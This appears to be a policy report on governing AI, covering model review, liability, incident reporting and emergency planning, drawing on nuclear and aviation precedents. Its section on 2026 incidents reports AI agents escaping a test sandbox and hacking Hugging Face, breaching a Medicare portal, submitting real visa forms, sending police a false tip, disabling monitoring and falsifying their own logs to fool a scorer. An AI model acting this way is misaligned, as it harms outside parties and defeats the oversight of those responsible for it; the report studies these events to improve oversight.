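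Developers worry about delay partly because a new version may fix a dangerous fault in the old one, so holding it back can cause the accident that the review was supposed to prevent. Regulators can limit the harm from delay by reviewing urgent fixes after release and by examining only what has changed. A few weeks' delay also seems bearable, given that OpenAI chose to pause some of its own training for two weeks.

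A government that can block a model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. This is a concern in the United States, where Anthropic clashed with the Department of War within the past year. Anthropic's proposal includes safeguards against abuse, and a law could require published reasons, a quick appeal to a court and an expiry date for every order. But the more a government has to prove before it acts, the harder it is to stop a model whose dangers nobody can yet demonstrate, which is what Calvin disliked about the leaked bill. Allowing a short suspension on modest evidence, and a longer one only if the evidence improves, seems a reasonable compromise.

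The shortage of experts is the hardest problem. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and thinks only a few of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Brundage and colleagues hope that private auditors will spare governments from hiring all the expertise themselves, and that auditors will form joint teams and automate routine checks. But private and public auditors would recruit from the same small pool, so audits have to concentrate on the few most capable models. Lomera shouldn't take its engineers away from the hospital for this. It can instead ask suppliers for an existing audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for public buyers, especially in health and defence.

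### Making somebody pay

Liability does not require anyone to approve a release. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, including those that no inspector thought of. That reason is currently weak for most break-ins by AI agents. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American law against hacking requires proof that somebody intended the intrusion, and there is no clear culprit when an agent acts by itself. A victim might still sue for negligence, but would have to show what the developer should have done differently.

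Nuclear law avoids this difficulty. The international conventions that countries drew up in the 1960s have five main rules:

- The operator of the plant pays for the damage, even if nobody was at fault.
- Victims claim from the operator alone and not from its suppliers.
- The operator must carry insurance or an equivalent guarantee.
- A country may cap the amount that the operator owes.
- The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims, and other member countries enforce the judgment.

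**Who is the operator?** A nuclear plant has one licence holder. The payment agent has a developer that updated the model, a contractor that connected it to the treasury's system, and a ministry that set the cap. The deployer is easiest to find and controls the permissions, but it can't repair the model and may not have much money. If victims could claim only from the deployer, the developer would lose a reason to make the model safer. It would therefore be better for AI liability law to drop the protection that nuclear liability law gives suppliers. The deployer could compensate victims at once, then recover the money from the developer if the model or an unannounced update caused the harm. Whoever runs a downloaded model is its operator, but a program that spreads by itself may have no operator.

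**AI losses are harder to insure when many customers use the same model.** Suppose that 1,000 offices each have a 1 per cent chance of losing a million dollars in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about 10 million a year and will almost never pay more than 20 million. If all the offices use the same model and one bad update would hit them all, the average is still 10 million, but once in a century, on average, the insurer owes a billion. It has to hold far more money in reserve or refuse the business. Some insurers have already asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly.

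Nuclear insurance also falls short when losses are very large. Japan required the owner of the Fukushima plant to have 120 billion yen of accident cover. Compensation after the 2011 disaster has exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than eighty times as much, and the company survived only with the state's help. In the United States, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, up to a total of about 16 billion dollars. A similar pool for AI developers would give each of them a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, which they may not have now.

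Past disasters suggest that a small country would struggle to collect compensation from abroad. The Soviet Union had joined neither nuclear liability convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to the other countries that the fallout reached. After the gas leak at Bhopal, India sued Union Carbide in the United States, but an American court sent the case back to India. The Indian government had claimed more than 3 billion dollars and settled in 1989 for 470 million. India at least had a Union Carbide subsidiary within its borders. Lomera might win a judgment against a developer with no assets there and then have to persuade a foreign court to enforce it, which no convention on AI obliges that court to do.

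The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If the maker is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer or the maker's representative in the EU. Only individuals can use these rules, so a ministry that had overpaid its suppliers could not claim.

Lomera can get much of the same protection by contract. The treasury could require the contractor to provide a local bank guarantee that pays on demand if the agent causes a loss. For the payment agent, a guarantee worth several days' payments at the cap would probably cover the money lost before a clerk notices. The hospital needs a guarantee too, but money can't undo a death in the waiting room, so it should run the trial in a few wards first.

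## Reporting and investigating incidents and near misses

A bank guarantee pays for the damage from an accident but does little to prevent the next one. Prevention requires people to report what went wrong, including near misses that caused no harm, and someone to find out why. The aviation industry has half a century of experience with both reporting and investigation.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

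In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA then asked pilots and controllers to report such events, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report, call the person who filed it if something is unclear, and then remove identifying details. They alert the FAA to urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database.

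In return for reporting a mistake within ten days, pilots avoid fines and licence suspensions even if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way. This protection applies only if they did not break the rule deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years, and it does not cover crimes or accidents.

Confidential reporting in aviation depends on an agency that receives reports but can't punish anyone, on reporters who have more to lose by staying silent than by reporting, and on reports that are hard to trace. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year, so an anonymous account of an aircraft at the wrong altitude could come from almost anyone. An anonymous account of an unreleased AI model escaping from a test could come from perhaps five companies, and readers would soon guess which. AI reporting laws also require the company to report, while in aviation the person who made the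 mistake can do so. A government that wanted to copy what works in aviation would have to accept confidential reports from AI developers' engineers and from the clerks and nurses who use AI at work.

### Investigators who can't punish anybody

Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board conducts these investigations. It can demand evidence but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes the probable cause and makes recommendations, which the government must answer within 90 days but may reject.

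Nobody can use the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, though victims can still sue and rely on the underlying facts. Witnesses therefore have less reason to keep quiet. Because the board is separate from the FAA, it is also free to criticise the agency, which might be slow to criticise itself.

Investigations depend on evidence and expertise. Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, and investigators have a legal right to them. The expertise can come from more than one country. When a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation, France's accident bureau read the recorders, and American investigators took part because an American company had designed the aircraft. No comparable rules exist for AI. If the model behind Lomera's triage system contributed to a death, Lomera would have no right to the developer's logs or to help from investigators in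 the developer's country.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Most of the serious agent incidents made public in 2026 happened during tests, and in each one an agent did something nobody had told it to do. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

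*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two cases at Anthropic. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the State Department processed. In the other, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

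Government testers have had similar trouble. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | 19 July | 21 July |
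| Breach of the Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | A month after discovery |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Unclear | October |
| Nineteen events in British tests | During ten evaluation runs | Unclear | July |

In the Philadelphia case, almost the whole delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed, so a legal deadline that starts at discovery would have made little difference, whereas better monitoring could have. In Australia's case, OpenAI knew and said nothing, and a deadline could have helped. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

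Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own test four days later. A reporting system that accepted reports only from developers would have missed this first warning.

OpenAI had internal warnings before the Hugging Face incident. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of the company's teams saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal system. The security team fixed the faults it knew about, and the tests resumed. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Two days after the system was back, the agents turned to Hugging Face.

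This is close to what happened at Dulles in 1974, when people inside one organisation saw a near miss about six weeks before the accident and their warning didn't reach those who needed it. A duty to report near misses to an outside body might have helped, mainly because somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the May events meant.

### An outside investigation on the company's terms

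OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine the break-in, something few companies do. Two came from METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 August OpenAI published its own 37-page account and the outsiders published 91 pages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their investigation.

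They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the text.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was much narrower than an aviation investigation. They looked mostly at one week in July, and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation or its plans for repairs. They could therefore explain a good deal about why the agents behaved as they did, but not why a warning from May failed to reach the people in charge in July. An aviation investigator would have made that question a priority, because it concerns the organisation and may well apply to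 other companies.

They also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, a problem that flight recorders don't have. A log that an agent can alter is weak evidence, so a developer or deployer has to keep a copy where the agent can't reach it. Matias and Zhang add that developers train some models in ways that reward them for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists don't yet have a reliable way to reduce this.

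### Who has to report what, and how fast

The table sets out the main reporting rules for advanced AI in the United States and the European Union.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of the largest models, to the state's emergency office | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
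| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of the largest models, to a new state agency | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Developers of the largest models, to the state | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay" |
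| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents, to those affected, the government and the public | "Control incidents" and near misses | None in law, because the guidance is voluntary |

The EU's code of practice sets more exact deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Sources differ on which countries have reporting duties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) listed China, along with the EU, as early as July 2025.

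The most useful definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), federal guidance from the American standards institute (NIST), an intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI. A control incident happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. This definition excludes cases where a person tricked the agent into acting, because the action was instructed. A control near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

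These terms don't match the ordinary meaning of a near miss, which depends on whether there was harm. The visa applications did little or no harm, so they would ordinarily be called a near miss, but under the guidance they are a full control incident. This is a strength of the guidance, because the developer can't avoid a report by arguing that nobody got hurt.

The guidance would be less useful to the agriculture ministry. The payment agent read the wrong line of an invoice while doing its assigned task and crossed no boundary, so the sixty overpayments would probably not count as a control incident. A government that copies the American definitions should add ordinary mistakes that could do serious harm, since a deployer will see many more of those than escapes.

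American federal policy may soon become stricter. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents with their models, and it has put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.

### Where the Hugging Face break-in falls below the threshold

The three state laws define a critical safety incident the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies four categories in that definition. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The break-in caused no such harm. The fourth covers deception by a model and applies only when three conditions all hold.

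| Condition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Perhaps |
| This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour | Probably, since the test was about hacking and not about deceiving OpenAI |
| It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Doubtful |

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the detailed reports came out. The falsified transcripts make the first condition easier to meet, although the agents' recorded reasoning suggests that the transcripts were meant to fool an automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The third condition remains the hardest to meet. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's officials decided the break-in did not meet the threshold. New York and Illinois will use the same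 definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have changed the result.

The EU's definition also depends mostly on harm. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The theft of credentials and some private data doesn't clearly fit any of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. OpenAI did inform the AI Office.

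Under the federal guidance, the break-in is plainly a control incident, and so are the events of late May, when agents reached the internet without permission. But the guidance is the only one of the rules that is voluntary, and it appeared three months after the break-in.

Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws get the order wrong. People usually find out by investigating whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident reveals a greater risk to the public, but the laws make the company settle these questions before anyone has to file a report. The reports need to contain little more than a date and a short summary, so OpenAI's voluntary posts told the public far more than the law would have required.

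OpenAI made its role public two days after the alert of 19 July, which would have met even the 72-hour deadline, so speed was not the main problem in this case. Governments that want to learn from such events should work more on the definition than on cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

### Where the European case stands

The Commission has not opened formal proceedings. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and Fischer and Presta also wrote that the AI Office had opened one. A Commission spokesperson has since said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January.

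If they do, the first dispute will be over whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened in tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, found that lawyers disagree about this. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A small country that wants to copy the EU's rules might wait for the outcome, since a rule that exempts laboratory tests would not have covered most of the year's known incidents.

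### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from September 2026, starts from the observation that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and voluntary disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
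3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers have to preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect a reporter from some legal consequences.
7. Make developers plan how to fix the failure, check that they do it, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

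The first two would have covered OpenAI's events in May. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which knew on 16 July that an agent had broken in. OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that the agent was one of its own. Aviation investigators already have the third and fifth. The third needs the most people, and most governments don't have them.

Without GovAI's last recommendation, the others would produce only an archive. METR has similarly proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

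Not all developers oppose stricter rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may be sincere, but OpenAI has already published its own failures, so it would also benefit if competitors had to do the same.

### Candid reports and the courts

A useful incident report records what failed, when engineers first knew of the problem and which safeguard was inadequate. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor needs the same information.

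California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, followed it with a subpoena, and sued the company on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and being a public nuisance, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint cites OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and listed its technical reports among the steps it had taken in response.

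According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint also accuses OpenAI of secrecy, alleging that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on the complaint's claims. Other developers will still notice that California sued the company with the most detailed public account of an agent incident.

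AI companies should not be given immunity, because the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to prevent accidents, and victims may have no other way to get compensation. Legal risk also doesn't stop every company from reporting, since OpenAI published its August report when a lawsuit was easy to foresee. But a company chooses what to include in a voluntary report, and after November its lawyers will probably choose more carefully.

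Aviation's compromise is to protect the incident report but not the underlying evidence. If AI followed the same rule, a developer's mandatory report, and what its staff tell a safety investigator, could not be used against them in court. Anyone with a legal right to the logs, emails and contracts could still obtain them, so a company could not shield that evidence by reporting the incident. The company would lose the protection if it reported late, left out something important or had caused the harm deliberately.

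This protection isn't complete, because a plaintiff can still learn from a report where to look for evidence. The investigator could keep the full version confidential and publish a shorter one that explains the cause. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could also combine and anonymise some reports, which would suit minor events better than a widely reported break-in. The EU has done less so far. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the report can still give a company's opponents evidence.

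Employees who see something like the events of late May should also be able to tell an outside body without losing their jobs. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some people reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easy to file and adopting strict conflict-of-interest rules.

### Near misses without a flood of trivial reports

Regulators have reason to fear that a duty to report near misses will bring in more reports than they can review. If one developer really lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests, and a government institute recorded nearly two unauthorised actions per evaluation run, the total across the industry could be large. An agency with four analysts and 5,000 reports may overlook a serious one, and companies could hide a serious event among hundreds of trivial ones.

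Near misses are still worth collecting, partly for statistical reasons. In the invented example of two safeguards, a developer's agents attempted 730 dangerous actions a year, of which fewer than four became accidents. If the number of attempts doubled, a regulator that counts only accidents would expect about seven the following year. But seven or more would occur by chance in about one year in twelve even at the old rate, so the regulator couldn't be sure that anything had changed. The monitor stops about 13 dangerous actions a week. If that number jumped to 26 and stayed there, the change would be obvious within a fortnight. It might only mean that the monitor had improved or that customers were using the agents more, but someone would know to investigate the cause.

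A regulator doesn't need a full report on each event to get this benefit. Arnold and Llerena suggest broad duties for short reports and narrow ones for demanding disclosures, with a simple notice first and details after the company has dealt with the incident. They would also let companies report many events periodically. In practice that could mean three levels:

| Event | What the developer or deployer sends |
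|---|---|
| Serious harm, or only one safeguard left between the event and serious harm | A notice within 24 to 72 hours, then a full account |
| A near miss with a cause that nobody had seen before | A one-page report within a month |
| A known and minor fault | A number in a monthly count |

Most of the learning happens at the middle level, because the agency can warn others about a new cause before it harms anyone. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see California's law mainly as a way to produce evidence for future policy. They list how to sort incident information among the design choices the state still has to make.

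The monthly counts matter because they can add up related events that are individually too small to report. The agriculture ministry's eleven early overpayments were events of this kind. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU's, which found that neither has a way to add up such events. Tech Policy Press published a similar criticism that draft EU guidance on serious incidents assumed one agent and one event, although several systems can cause a failure together.

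### A reporting system for seven people

Lomera can't set up a NASA or an accident board, but it can copy their separation from the regulator. The treasury approves contracts and can punish an office that breaks the rules, so it is the wrong body for offices to report their own mistakes to. The university that lent engineers to the audit office has no such power, so one of its lecturers could spend a few hours a week receiving the reports, and call in the government's two engineers when an event needs investigating.

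The reporting form needs only four questions: what happened and when, which version of the model was running, what stopped it or would have stopped it, and which other offices use the same system. A clerk should be able to fill in the form within ten minutes or answer the questions by telephone.

Anonymity will not protect staff much in a country with three dangerous AI systems, because everyone will know which clerk was on duty. Reporting will depend more on the promise not to punish. The treasury's circular should state plainly that no one will be disciplined for an honest mistake that they report within a week. Falsifying a record, or hiding a fault that later hurts a patient, remains punishable.

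A contract can fill the gap on the developer's side by requiring the supplier to tell the hospital within 72 hours of learning of a serious fault in the same model anywhere in the world, and to keep the logs for a year. The circular should also require offices to store their own copy of the logs where the agent can't access it. Lomera should publish one address for urgent messages from foreign developers and have somebody check it every day, because such messages can otherwise end up in a general inbox, as OpenAI's did even in Australia, a rich country with a large civil service.

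Karsia has enough staff to separate enforcement from investigation. Its market authority can order repairs and impose fines, and its research institute can investigate. The authority may act on the institute's published findings but should have no access to what witnesses told the investigators in confidence.

### Signs that the system is failing

A minister can judge a reporting system without understanding the technology. These are the signs to look for:

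- **Nobody reports anything.** An office that uses an agent every day and has had no near misses for a year is almost certainly not looking, or its staff are afraid. None of the known break-ins by agents has clearly met California's definition, so its silence about them says little about safety.
- **Outsiders find the incidents first.** Victims, journalists and rival laboratories will sometimes be quicker. If they usually are, the monitoring or the duty to report isn't working.
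- **The same cause keeps coming back.** A second report of double payments after a dropped connection means that somebody read the first one and changed nothing, or that nobody read it.
- **Every report blames a person.** "The clerk should have paid more attention" describes what happened at the end. An investigator should go on to ask why one tired clerk was the last safeguard.
- **Reports stop after someone is punished.** A sudden fall in the numbers may follow a dismissal and not an improvement in the system.
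- **Recommendations get no reply.** Each one should have a name, a date and an answer, even if the answer is no.

A rise in reports during the first year or two is usually a good sign, because it means people are starting to trust the reporting system. An auditor can check whether incidents are being reported by comparing the reports with a record that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, such as the treasury system's log of every batch it freezes. If the system froze nine batches last quarter and the university received two reports, the auditor should find out why the other seven weren't reported.

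## Preparing for an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a failure too fast or too widespread for the office that runs the system to handle alone. A bad update to a model that the hospital, the treasury and the waterworks all use could cause one within a morning. Incident reports help prevent later accidents, but while an accident is still spreading, officials have only hours to respond and must rely mostly on what they arranged beforehand.

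### Six things to arrange beforehand

| What has to exist | What it could look like in Lomera | Can Lomera do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A named authority | The digital ministry's lawyer, with a deputy in the treasury, who can act without asking a minister | Yes |
| A contact at each major provider | A telephone number that a person answers at night, tested every three months | Only if the supplier agrees |
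| A severity scale | Three levels, each tied to an action | Yes |
| Power to suspend a service | A treasury circular for public offices and licence conditions for banks | Yes for local use, no for the model itself |
| A fallback for essential services | Paper triage forms, nurses on call, printed pump schedules | Yes, though it costs the most |
| Exercises | Two mornings a year when the hospital works without its triage system | Yes |

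The severity scale should depend on what a nurse or clerk can see, because at first nobody will know the cause. At level one, a single office has a problem and its fallback works, so it logs the fault. At level two, an essential service is affected or two offices report the same fault, and the named authority takes over. At level three, people are getting hurt or an essential service has no fallback, and the whole government helps.

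Rich countries are not far ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, but Narayan told Parliament in October that the government was only taking "the first steps" in planning for AI agents that cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

### China's four phases

China has added AI to its general emergency planning. Its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the response to any emergency into four phases, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest what each could involve for AI:

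- Prevention and preparedness: developers plan safeguards for each level of dangerous capability and set up direct channels to the authorities.
- Monitoring and early warning: developers test models regularly, and data centres watch for models that copy themselves.
- Response and rescue: developers restrict or withdraw the model, and data centres cut off its hardware.
- Recovery and reconstruction: investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and staff rehearse past incidents.

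In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued a guide for generative AI providers that follows the same four stages. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and ranks them partly by the importance of the affected service, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security* lists four grades in the draft, from "general" to "particularly severe".

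Zhang and colleagues want to build developers' safety frameworks into the first two phases. Providers of many public AI services in China must already register their models, submit documents and pass an assessment before launch. The main standard covers 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination, fair business, individual rights and reliability. The proposal would add a safety framework to the required documents and would add tests for catastrophic abilities to the assessment.

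Zhang and colleagues see China, the EU and American states converging on such frameworks. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should also estimate when their models might pass the highest risk level, which gives authorities time to plan. California and New York rely on publication and fines, which can reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Under the Chinese proposal, a regulator could refuse to register the model, which is a stronger power if the regulator can judge the tests. Voluntary promises have a poor record. Of the twenty companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework, eight had failed to do so, including all three Chinese companies.

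The proposal concentrates on preventing catastrophes, which Zhang and colleagues compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A country without an AI developer can do little to prevent a catastrophe, so it has a greater need to prepare for one.

Lomera can copy how China handled OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Lomera's treasury could impose the same restrictions by issuing a circular, without needing any power over the developer.

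### Plans that nobody has tried

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping control, a foreign power stealing a powerful model, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its ten recommendations include an emergency unit, a hotline staffed by AI specialists, auditors embedded in AI developers, regular drills and a clear division of work between agencies.

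Two years later, the government has acted on only some of this. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA advised developers to score incidents by severity, run drills, accept reports from outsiders and build ways to stop agents quickly, but the guidance is voluntary. METR's team at Anthropic resembles the proposed auditors, but it works under a private arrangement. The division of work is still a problem. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports that the new task force leaves out CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Experts told Geller that the task force could therefore struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure.

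In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed the same problems at the Athens Roundtable, which met in London. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises their discussion. Many organisations have a response plan, they found, but staff have never tried it or have forgotten their training. Several recommendations gathered notable support, though not consensus:

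- Major developers and deployers should demonstrate that they can respond to an incident before they launch a high-risk system.
- Governments should create emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds and a defined leader.
- Regulators should hold exercises that reveal which organisations depend on one another.
- A public register should show who uses AI in high-stakes settings, so that investigators can find out where else a faulty model is running.
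- Developers should adopt a formal policy for preventing major accidents, and circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.

The agriculture ministry's daily cap is a circuit breaker, and Lomera's week of phone calls started a register. The experts disagreed about imposing duties before any harm has occurred. Some considered such duties speculative and hard to defend politically. This objection is weaker for fallbacks such as paper triage forms, which are just as useful in a power cut.

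Thresholds for emergency powers are harder to agree on. A bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the power would cover systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises three newer proposals from California and Congress for not defining what would trigger emergency action. None of the three was law by 23 November.

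The British government rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This argument works well for an escaped agent but poorly for a faulty triage system, because switching that off in one hospital protects the hospital's patients. The government is seeking power to order this kind of local shutdown. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes a proposal to let ministers order companies in health, energy, water and other sectors to disable a supplier's products on national security grounds. Ministers could keep the supplier's name secret, which would be a mistake in an AI emergency because other users of the model need to know.

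### How countries warn each other about radiation

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found fallout on their shoes. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The duty begins when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The government where the accident happened must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, where and when, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then send them whatever information they need to limit the harm. Each member names a contact point that is always available.

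The convention has two weaknesses. The country where the accident happens decides whether the release could matter to other countries, and it faces no fine for staying silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source, and no government ever reported an accident. The levels in Europe were harmless, so the convention may not have required a report, but Europeans knew about the cloud only because they had their own instruments.

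An AI developer's government could have a duty to warn other countries when a fault in the developer's model, or an agent that has escaped control, may harm essential services there. It could often identify those countries from the developer's customer list, but the list would miss people who had downloaded the model and offices that had bought it as part of another company's product.

A small country also can't assume that warnings will reach it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that Britain plans to restrict international information sharing under its cyber security bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. To detect problems without outside warning, Lomera has an engineer rerun a set of old test cases every week.

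### Planning with a chemical plant's neighbours

On 10 July 1976, a chemical plant near Milan released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic substance, over the town of Seveso. The authorities did not begin evacuating residents until 16 days later. The first European directive named after the town followed in 1982.

Under the current Seveso directive, a site's duties depend on how much of a dangerous substance it holds, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must register and have a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, the operator must also write a safety report and an emergency plan for the site, and the local authorities must plan for the surrounding area. The operator and the authorities must review their plans at least every three years and test them where necessary. People who could be affected receive instructions at least every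 five years without having to ask, and sites must share information if they are close enough for an accident at one to trigger an accident at another.

A 1992 United Nations convention extends this planning across borders. If a site holds enough of a dangerous substance and an accident there could affect another country, the host government must tell that country in advance. The two governments then try to make their emergency plans compatible, and people on both sides of the border get the same opportunity to comment. If the governments disagree about whether the site meets these conditions, either can take the question to an expert commission.

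| Rule | What triggers the duty | What could trigger it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification convention | An actual or likely release that may affect another country | A fault or escaped agent that may harm essential services abroad |
| Seveso directive | The quantity of a dangerous substance on site | The number of essential services that depend on one model |
| UN industrial accidents convention | The quantity, plus possible effects across a border | Essential services in another country that depend on the model |

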